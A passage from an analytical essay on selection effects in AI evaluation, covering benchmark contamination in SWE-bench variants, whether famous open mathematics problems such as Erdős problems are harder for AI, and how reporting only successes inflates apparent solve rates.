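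Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with SWE-rebench. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the newer SWE-rebench tasks. The newer tasks are too recent for the model to have memorised their fixes, but the disguise removed only 11 of the roughly 30 points between the two scores. The other 18 or so could be due to harder or less clearly described tasks, or to memories that survived the disguise. The model may also have known the newer projects less well, but no comparison of the projects' popularity is available to test this.

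OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describes it as more difficult in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its 731 public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, so a lower score than on SWE-bench Verified could just as easily reflect the languages or the difficulty as unfamiliar projects. Contamination was also less severe. In OpenAI's tests, models recalled details less often, and none reproduced a complete fix word for word.

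The best scores on SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from difficulty that better models could overcome, although the public tasks also had time to enter training data. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, but others have hidden requirements that a model would have to guess or already know.

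None of these comparisons changes only the popularity of the projects. The closest is SWEE-Bench, from *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, where GPT-4o did about as well on libraries with few stars as on SWE-bench. So there is stronger evidence that models are familiar with benchmark items than that they fix bugs better in popular projects because they know those projects. A cleaner experiment would use new bugs of similar size and clarity, half from famous projects and half from obscure ones.

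### When familiarity is a useful skill

If an AI agent will work mostly with popular software, its knowledge of that software should count toward its score, so evaluators should not try to remove every kind of familiarity. Companies pay more for engineers who already know the software they will work on, and an engineer who finds the right Django file from memory is good at the job.

Software use is heavily concentrated. On the list of Python packages behind SWEE-Bench, the top package had about 1.5 billion downloads a month, roughly 15,000 times as many as the last. Many downloads come from builds and other automatic processes, so these figures do not measure the number of users. Even so, a typical Python program is far more likely to rely on a package near the top of the list than one near the bottom. A test that gave every package equal weight would underrate a model that knew the common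 ones well.

This argument applies more to using popular libraries than to repairing them. Millions of people build websites with Django, but few fix bugs in Django itself, which is what SWE-bench tests. Most write their own code on top of it, and a model may know Django thoroughly without having seen any of that code. A test of ordinary Django work would have the model use Django in a project it hasn't seen.

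How much familiarity should count depends on the target population. Knowing a subject or project is a fair advantage if the agent will work on the same subjects and projects in roughly the same proportions as in the test. Having memorised a fix is never a fair advantage, because that bug has already been fixed.

Familiarity can also affect the cost of a task more than the chance of solving it. When the projects in SWE-bench Verified were disguised, DeepSeek-v4-Flash still solved 66.8% of the tasks, but it processed about three and a half times as much input text per task. A company that uses such an agent on its own private code might notice higher bills before it notices any drop in the share of tasks solved.

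## Famous open problems and how hard they look

A bug in Django comes with a published fix that a model may have memorised. An open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so popularity can distort a test of open problems in the opposite direction. Many people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem that is still open, while hardly anybody may have tried an obscure one. The famous problem's reputation gives it a high apparent difficulty, but it may or may not be hard for an AI system trying it for the first time. The events of 2026 provide a lot of evidence on that question.

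### What failed attempts reveal

Suppose mathematicians have posed 1,000 problems, half easy and half hard, and cannot tell which are which. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success on an easy problem and a 0.1% chance on a hard one. After one attempt on every problem, about 475 easy problems and 500 hard ones are still open, so about 49% of the open problems are easy. After 100 attempts on each, about three easy problems and 452 hard ones are still open.

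In general, after n failed attempts on each open problem,

share of open problems that are easy = 0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.95ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ).

| Failed attempts | Share of open problems that are easy | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.65% | 0.13% |

A new attempt is about nineteen times less likely to succeed on a problem with 100 failed attempts than on a problem with one. Suppose nine-tenths of all open problems had one failed attempt and the other, famous tenth had 100. A solver who tried every problem once would solve about 2.25% of them. On a test made only of the famous problems, the same solver would score 0.13%, so the covariance in the bias formula is negative.

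This calculation treats fame as a count of serious attempts, but nobody keeps such a count, and a problem can also become famous because it is easy to state or has a prize. The calculation also assumes that famous and obscure problems started with the same mix of easy and hard. Mathematicians may avoid problems that look hopeless, which leaves some very hard ones obscure. Finally, the calculation assumes that the chance of success never changes, but a new method can suddenly make an old problem easy.

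Two other assumptions matter more for AI: that attempts are independent, and that humans and AI find the same problems hard. Specialists in a field learn the same methods from the same papers, so a hundred of them may all fail for the same reason. Suppose 50 of the 500 easy problems need a method from another field that no specialist thinks of using. Those 50 stay open no matter how often the specialists try. After 100 attempts, about 53 of the 505 problems still open are easy for a solver who knows the method. That is 10% instead of 0.65%, and this solver's next attempt has about a 0.6% chance of success, more than four times the figure in the table.

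### The first Erdős problems to fall

Thomas Bloom had something like the survival argument in mind when he started his website of Erdős problems in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he hoped modern methods would clear away many of the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

Some of the obscure problems listed as open had already been resolved. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A few weeks earlier, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had announced an AI solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published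 a resolution in 1977. Barreto and his friend Liam Price then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain why Bloom used to object when people treated his website as a benchmark. Its problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work people have put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure, forgotten until the website publicised them, and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. The survival argument predicts this for problems with few failed attempts.

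Adamczewski and Bloom also name three exceptions, problems 90, 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields and had led to many papers and partial results. Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. This result fits the calculation about specialists who miss a method from another field.

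By the website's own count, the share of its problems with a resolution rose from 35.5% to 47.2% over the period covered by *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a tracker that does not credit AI with any particular solution. If AI did find many of the solutions, the remaining problems are ones that both AI and humans have tried and failed to solve, so they should on average be harder for AI than the original set was.

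### Choosing the hardest Erdős problems

Bloom and Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site still open in August. He wanted those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

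Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved none.

Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run but spent $405 on it, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The evaluators had metered Astra at another model's prices, which were about half its own, so its failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. This nearly doubled the budget but added only one solved problem.

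An earlier experiment chose its problems differently, using every Erdős problem statement that volunteers had already translated into Lean, whether or not the problem was interesting. In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team reported that it had tested a formal proof-search agent on these 353 statements. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

The hard selection seems harder than the mixed one, even though Astra's 3% on it is no worse than the agent's 2.5% on the mixed one. Astra is a newer system, and four others with the same budget scored zero. A single zero would be weak evidence, since a system with a 2.5% success rate would solve none of 68 problems about one time in six. Four zeros are stronger evidence, but not four times as strong, because all four systems faced the same problems and may have failed for the same reasons.

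The agent's nine successes were also less impressive than the count suggests. The 353 statements included separate parts of one problem and weaker or stronger variants of others, and the nine that the agent resolved came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved, and two were still open when they wrote. Selecting problems that somebody has already formalised is a convenience filter, like selecting software tasks that have a thorough test suite. FrontierMath Erdős depends less on this filter, because its builders wrote Lean statements for 17 problems that had none.

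#### Problems that AI had already failed to solve

Bloom could choose only from problems that were still open in August, which excluded the unit distance conjecture and the other two famous problems that AI had already solved. OpenAI had announced on August 1 that an unreleased model called Astra had solved three more problems posed by Erdős. A pre-release version of Astra was then tested on a set that excluded the problems Astra had already solved.

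This benchmark contains only problems that nobody had solved, which is the reverse of the bomber story, where Wald's colleagues saw only the planes that came back. Astra's 3% is a fair measure of how it does on the important Erdős problems left after several months of AI attempts, but it probably understates how Astra would have done on the important ones that were open at the start of 2026.

The Lean requirement lowers the score too. A system may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that aren't yet in Lean's library. It then scores nothing for that problem, although a mathematician would give the argument some credit.

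#### Bloom's favourite topics

Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "very personal and subjective" and admit that it is heavily biased towards Erdős's and Bloom's favourite topics. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom would find it surprising if one new insight settled all seven, but it could in principle happen, and it would raise Astra's score from 3% to 13%.

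Another three of the 68 conjectures come from a single problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to paint a plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Proving one would disprove the other two. The score therefore rests on fewer than 68 independent items, though this doesn't make the problems too easy or too hard.

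### The same problems, several times over

After the main run, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts at many of the problems, with varying budgets and settings. They warn that these extra attempts don't provide a benchmark score, but the results are one of the few sources of evidence on whether attempts behave as the survival calculation assumes.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
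|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets whose subsets all have different sums) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 (colouring infinite networks) | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 (trees inside networks) | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (how dense a restricted network can be) | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

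The invented calculation assumed that each attempt at an easy problem had a 5% chance of success. Astra actually solved two problems on every attempt and most of the others on none. One failure is therefore a fairly good sign that Astra will fail again on the same problem, but it isn't conclusive. If Astra solves a problem a third of the time, as it did with 548 and 571, it would still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time, so it can probably solve some of the 56.

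Human failures were much weaker evidence of what Astra could solve. Erdős died in 1996, so his problem 74 had been open for at least thirty years when Astra settled it in all six attempts, one of which took five hours. The problem concerns networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that after removing a few links from any finite piece, you can colour its points with two colours so that no linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of links to remove grew with the size of the piece. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if that number grows slowly enough. The argument is elementary, and the six disproofs seem to contain three distinct versions of it.

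Problem 1 is older still, dating from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Every selection of the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) has a different total. Erdős conjectured that no other set of the same size with this property could fit into a range smaller than theirs by more than some fixed factor. Astra found that the range can be smaller by any factor if the set is large enough.

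Erdős problems that mathematicians have long failed to solve can therefore be easy for a particular AI system, at least in the sense that it solves them reliably for less than the price of a laptop. No one could have picked out the easy ones from the problems' histories, and Bloom chose all 68 because they looked hard.

### Problems with a computer-checkable answer

Epoch AI has a second test of this kind, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with about 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed problems that were of inherent interest and had resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board that included Bloom reviewed them. A computer also has to be able to check a solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer could check a finished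 grid in moments but could never search through all the possible ones.

The editors sort the problems into four levels of importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". Even at the lowest level, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. In the survival calculation, two failed attempts leave the share of easy problems at 47%, barely lower than at the start. A team may make dozens of attempts before it gives up, so the rule is probably stricter than this calculation implies. But it guarantees far fewer failures than people usually associate with an "open problem", and a longer history of failure is likely only at the higher levels.

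Epoch AI concedes that requiring checkable answers favours questions that ask for a concrete object, and that the problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory. It also says that AI may be especially well suited to such problems. If so, the collection could be harder than average for humans but easier than average for AI.

Some of the problems may have no solution, because they ask for an object that may not exist, and a program can check an object but not a claim that none exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable in this way. First Proof, a test of questions that mathematicians had already answered but not published, avoids this difficulty. One of the problems that might have been impossible amounted to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*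 reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in December 2026 and that a computer has checked the proof of the main result in Lean.

Epoch AI retires a problem from the benchmark once an AI system solves it, and so sensibly reports no percentage scores for individual systems. A percentage of the remaining problems would stay close to zero however quickly AI improved, because solved problems are removed.

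### Famous problems in late 2026

A list chosen by fame avoids this trouble if it keeps problems after somebody solves them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

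If a ranking based on mentions includes papers written after a problem was solved, newly solved problems will rise in it, because a celebrated proof leads to a burst of papers about the problem. The effect should be negligible for a problem that mathematicians have discussed for a century, but it could lift a lesser-known one into the bottom of the top 100. Even if half of the 32 had entered the list that way, the other 16 would still be four times the old record for a full year.

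The comparison with earlier decades is less secure. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* lists several reasons why the conjectures people remember may be unrepresentative. Recently solved ones are probably easier to remember, old ones may be more memorable if somebody solved them, and especially hard ones may attract more attention. A ranking by mentions could also miss problems that mathematicians solved in the 1990s and have hardly discussed since. That would make past progress look slower than it was, though probably not by enough to change the overall picture.

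#### The Riemann hypothesis

The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It had been open for more than a century and a half when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models. Alpöge and Claude later produced a Lean version of the proof, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists as checked in under 48 hours.

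An OpenAI model had proved a weaker result in early October. It rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they could still have been, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). One mathematician, Tim Santens, had considered such a result "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). A proof of the full hypothesis followed within seven weeks.

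Failed attempts by AI were also a poor guide to the problem's difficulty. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) mentions that in August Anthropic had published an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis. In the survival calculation, that attempt would be a little more evidence that the problem was hard. But the calculation assumes that the solver stays the same, and AI systems were changing every few weeks.

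The proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do by itself. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement that the discovery came from "working with Claude", and a skilled mathematician may have contributed a good deal to the search. FrontierMath Erdős allows no human help, so its much smaller results are easier to interpret.

#### Counterexamples and known techniques

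Some people attributed the early successes to AI being good at a particular kind of problem. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* divides the results up to August 2026 into two groups: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and uses of known techniques that experts had not applied to the problem. If most of the successes were counterexamples, AI might be solving famous problems only where mathematicians had believed a false conjecture.

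The later figures don't support that. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples account for about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure, 21%, for the results that OpenAI released in October. Disproofs were more common in the papers that Jin and colleagues examined, where they made up about 35% of reported full resolutions. Some of those disproofs may not have given a counterexample, and many of the problems were much less famous.

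The point about known techniques is harder to test. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques, and the same could be true of many later ones. But a new combination of old methods can settle a famous problem, as happened with the unit distance result. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his from ergodic theory had turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The survival argument fails for problems that can be solved this way, because a model trained on papers from every field can try tricks where specialists would never think to use them.

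### Whether fame still predicts difficulty

A high rate of success on famous problems doesn't prove that they are easy, because AI systems may have tried them more often. With the chances used in the survival calculation, it would take about 380 attempts on each of 100 famous problems to solve 32 of them. If obscure problems had only ten attempts each, about 20% would be solved. A larger share of the famous problems would then be solved, even though each attempt on one was nineteen times less likely to succeed than an attempt on an obscure problem.

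Problems that get more attention do seem to attract more AI attempts. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as warning that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. A company would also gain far more publicity from solving the Riemann hypothesis than from solving an obscure problem, so it has reason to spend more on the famous one. Nobody has published how many attempts went into each of djbinder's top 100.

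Repeated attempts by one system are less useful than this arithmetic suggests, as Astra's 172 failures show. Attempts by new systems are more useful, and there were many new systems in 2026.

A fairer comparison would hold effort roughly constant, as OpenAI's October release nearly does. OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, with an average of about three hours of computing per result. Leech and colleagues note that 90 of the 372 were on a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model got results on 18% of the top problems and 8% of the others. If some were not, the gap would be wider.

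This is the reverse of what the survival argument predicts, but the evidence has weaknesses. The 4,000 problems were all fairly prominent, so the comparison is weak evidence about obscure ones. Some of the 372 results settle only special cases. AI ranked the problems by importance, which is related to fame but not the same. The top 500 may also contain more problems from fields where AI does well. OpenAI also put extra effort into at least one famous problem, the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

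Fame could plausibly make an open problem easier for AI. A famous problem has decades of papers on partial results, failed approaches and equivalent forms, and a model learns from them in training. An obscure problem may have only one paragraph at the end of an old paper. Familiarity with the subject can help even when nobody has published a solution, and problems that more people have failed to solve usually have more written about them.

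One result counts slightly against this. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each system an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but they report that the same library made no difference in an earlier test on conjectures about integer sequences. Most of those conjectures are obscure, though, so the library may have contained little about them, and the models had probably already learned much of the useful material in training.

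Fame probably predicted difficulty for AI until about the middle of 2026. Most of the Erdős problems AI had solved by then were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. Fame now seems to be a weak guide to difficulty for the strongest systems, at least in the areas of mathematics where they have had most success. It may still work for weaker or cheaper systems, since the four that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős had the same budget of $300 per problem as Astra. A benchmark of famous problems could therefore understate one system's ability on open problems in general and overstate another's.

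## Counting solved problems without the failures

For its October release, OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems its model had tried. Most reports of AI solving open problems don't include such a figure, because the people running the system announce only the successes. A star threshold selects items before a test, while this reporting bias selects them afterwards, based on whether AI solved them.

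In the bias formula, an item's chance of selection (w) now depends on the model's success on it (y). If a company announces every success and no failures, w equals y, and the announced items have a success rate of 100% however weak the model is. Suppose instead that the company also publishes a share r of its failures, and that p is the true success rate. Then

apparent success rate = p ÷ (p + r(1 − p)).

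A model that solves 10% of the problems it tries would appear to solve 53% if the company published one failure in ten.

Readers can't estimate a model's success rate from ten announced proofs without knowing how many problems it tried. A model could produce ten proofs by solving half of 20 problems or one in 400 of 4,000. The number of proofs also rises if a company tries more problems with the same model, and that increase can look like progress in AI.

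### Tao's criticisms

Terence Tao discussed this weakness in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that most of the evidence about AI and open problems had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He named four shortcomings: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human help and contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

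Reporting only successes understates the cost of a solution, which includes the failed attempts before it. If each attempt costs $1,000 and one in fifty succeeds, a solution costs about $50,000, but a report that omits the failures would show only $1,000.

Human help is hard to judge from a finished proof. After Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the mathematics blogger Persiflage wondered in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) how much of Alpöge's record came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing power. Persiflage guessed that it was some of both.

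*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes a physics problem that GPT-5 Pro solved only after a small hint. Alex Lupsasca asked the model for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial ones. Lupsasca then gave a new copy of the model a simpler version of the equation, without the black hole. The new copy solved that version and then the original. A report of the final answer alone would have omitted both the failure and the hint.

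That collection consists of cases in which GPT-5 contributed something, so it cannot show how often the model does so. But Bubeck says that one of the experiments, on a recent result in optimisation, was his first of its kind and that he had tried no other paper. This makes it much better evidence than the same result picked from fifty attempts, although it is still only one case.

Contamination, in Tao's sense, ranges from reproducing a solution already in the literature to combining known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians often do. One of OpenAI's August results, on repeated quantum games, seems to be of the second kind. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes the proof as starting where his own 2016 paper left off, then overcoming the limits of his approach with tricks that specialists in two other fields probably knew.

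Readers can't easily tell the two kinds apart if a paper leaves out its sources. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) said that OpenAI's October papers can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations, and invited mathematicians to help revise them.

Unpublished work can raise the same question. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model had solved one of the seven problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. The model had proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI had started the effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, and the two had been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool.

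*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of what followed. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the drafts or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. This exchange doesn't show that the model used the drafts, but outsiders cannot rule that out by reading the proof.

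Yuen's experience also shows the lack of comparisons between models. A month before the August announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the same quantum problem, and it made little progress. Other mathematicians have presumably had similar failures but never mentioned them, because no later success gave them a reason to. Even Yuen's comparison is rough, since he and OpenAI may have put very different amounts of effort into their attempts.

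### The ten results of August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on 1 August 2026. All ten concerned problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into papers, and the model then wrote Lean proofs that a computer could check.

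OpenAI's announcement did not include the number of attempts, as Willison (2026) pointed out the same day in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison took OpenAI to mean that each solution cost less than $2,000, but the wording could equally mean that all ten together cost about $2,000, or $200 each.

Three weeks later, Persiflage, in *OpenAI, updated* (2026), repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions", which would be a success rate of 2%. Persiflage did not know how reliable the source was. A commenter had heard that OpenAI also had plenty of unreleased results, which is consistent with OpenAI's phrase "a selection". If so, the model solved more than ten of the 500 problems, and its success rate was higher than 2%.

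If the rumour is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published solution cost about $10,000 or $100,000, depending on how one reads the $2,000 figure. Either could be a good price for solving a problem that had gone unsolved for decades, but both are far more than the successful attempts alone cost.

### The 4,000 problems of October

The October release came with more information. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems and that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 sets. A set can contain a main result, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, so the number of problems the model succeeded on is closer to 372 than to 722.

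Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but not all of the results are full solutions. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), they "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI presented 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. They also counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results as of 10 October. The same release therefore yields several rates:

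- 9.3% for any published result (372)
- 5.9% for full solutions (about 234)
- 3.9% for results that already had a complete Lean proof (about 156)

The last figure was bound to rise, because OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by the same date, but these changes hardly affect any of these rates.

OpenAI's release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call them "major" open problems, so they are unlikely to be a random sample of all unsolved problems in mathematics. The selection rule could easily change the success rate. If OpenAI had removed problems that looked hopeless, for example, the model would have solved a larger share of the rest without being any better at mathematics.

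Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a social media post by Elliot Glazer. Their summary includes neither the list of problems behind the 45% nor the standard for success. The 45% rate does not match the August results, which were reported without an attempt count and would give that rate only if there had been about 22 attempts. The two figures may therefore not measure the same thing, so the fall from 45% to 9% is not evidence that the model got worse.

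The cost is clearer than in August, but the information is still incomplete. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking", which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That average excludes failed attempts. If failures used as much computing as successes, the total was about 32 hours for each published result. Failures may well have used more, because a system can stop early if it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit.

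OpenAI also said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost all of the results. This largely rules out human guidance during those runs, which addresses one of Tao's criticisms. But the statement doesn't include how many times the model tried each problem. If it tried each of the 4,000 problems three times, it would have made 12,000 attempts, and its success rate per attempt would be about 3%.

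The October release is still much better evidence than the August one. If the rumoured figure of 500 problems and the later figure of 4,000 are both about right, OpenAI tried eight times as many problems in October and published 37 times as many results. Its success rate would then be more than four times as high, so the extra attempts would explain only part of the increase. A better model could have raised the rate, but so could an easier list of problems or a looser standard for what to publish.

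### Why 13 of 700 is not a success rate

Google DeepMind's January 2026 screening of 700 Erdős problems also has a known denominator. Gemini solved four of the problems and found existing solutions to nine others. These 13 positive outcomes are 1.9% of the list, but that percentage has little meaning because it combines two different tasks.

The denominator for the solve rate should be the number of problems that were really open, which is at most 691 after excluding the nine rediscoveries. That gives a rate of about 0.6%, which may be slightly too low because other problems on the list may have forgotten solutions that Gemini missed.

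The success rate for finding old solutions depends on how many of the listed problems had one, which nobody knows. Finding nine was excellent work if only ten problems had one, but if 200 did, the search missed nearly all of them. We can't tell which is closer from the 691 problems without a rediscovered solution, just as nobody could tell from the returning bombers alone how many planes had been hit in the engines.

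The total of 13 also doesn't measure how much work the experts had to do. A system that gave 13 correct answers and no answer to the rest would be far more useful than one that also produced 687 convincing but wrong proofs, although both would have the same score. A computer can easily reject wrong proofs if they are written in Lean, but mathematicians have to read the ones written in ordinary prose.

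### Rates that cannot be ranked

The table lists these results alongside others that have at least a partial count of the problems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, the test with unpublished answers, in which the organisers ran four AI systems on ten questions and sent the 39 submissions to thirty expert referees.

| List | Model and cost | Selection rule | Standard for success | Result |
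|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős screening, January 2026 | Gemini | 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open | new or rediscovered solution | 13 (1.9%), of which 4 new (0.6%) |
| Formalised Erdős statements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind's proof-search agent, a few hundred dollars per problem | all 353 statements that volunteers had put into Lean | Lean proof or disproof | 9 (2.5%) |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | internal Astra, about $2,000 in total or per solution | no progress on the main result for a decade | new result, selected for release | 10 of a rumoured 500 (2%) |
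| Prize problems, September 2026 | internal OpenAI model, millions of dollars | the six open Millennium problems and a few others | full solution | 1 announced |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | pre-release GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem | 68 conjectures chosen for difficulty and interest | Lean proof or disproof within budget | 2 (3%) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | internal OpenAI model, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | about 4,000 problems, with no rule in the announcement | full solution or substantial progress | 372 (9%), of which about 234 full (6%) |
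| First Proof, second round, 2026 | four AI systems | 10 questions with short, unpublished proofs | a passing grade for at least one system | 7 (70%) |

The cost of the prize problems comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The rates in the last column are not directly comparable. First Proof has by far the highest rate, but all its questions had short proofs, whereas some of the open problems may need a proof hundreds of pages long or be impossible to settle. First Proof also counts a question as answered if any of the four systems passed. If each system had passed on different questions, none would have answered more than four of the ten.

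Later Erdős lists leave out problems that AI has already solved, so a better model can score lower on a newer list than a weaker model did on an older one.

Chance alone makes the small lists hard to compare. Astra succeeded on two of 68 problems, so a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from about 0.4% to 10%. That range includes every percentage in the table except First Proof's. The interval for OpenAI's October rate is only about one percentage point either way, but it applies only to problems selected by the same unknown method.

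The standards for success differ too. A Lean proof must settle the exact statement, while a referee can accept a written proof and OpenAI could publish a special case. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Tao, argues that a benchmark score and a claim to have solved an open problem describe different achievements and don't belong on one scale of capability. It calls for researchers to report the target statement, model, computing power and human help with each result.

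Even a complete list of problems may leave out failed attempts. Without those, djbinder's count can show how fast mathematics is changing, but not how likely a particular system is to solve the next problem.

### What one solution proves

Still, a correct proof is correct no matter how many failures came before it, so one solution is enough to show that AI can solve a famous open problem. A model can't guess a 60-page proof the way it can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Proofs and Prompts reports that Tim Santens responded to the October release by writing that mathematics would have to undergo "a massive transformation" given that such models exist. His conclusion doesn't depend on whether the success rate was 9% or 2%.

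The reply is even stronger when a single success has serious consequences. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography. An attacker who found a serious flaw in widely used cryptography would not care how many attempts had failed first. For safety, a company's best result can matter more than its average.

However, the reply depends on reliable checking. Suppose a model fails on 3,600 problems but produces a plausible proof for each, and reviewers wrongly accept 1% of them. The company would then announce 36 false solutions, and readers would need to know about the 3,600 failures to understand why. Checking the proofs in Lean removes most of this risk if the formal statement matches the original problem.

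A solution also reflects the whole effort behind it, including the computing budget and any human help, so it does not show what the model can do for an ordinary user. Scientific American reported that in First Proof's pilot round in February, companies' opaque internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models. Stronger models, more computing power and more human help could all have contributed, and outsiders could not tell how much each mattered.

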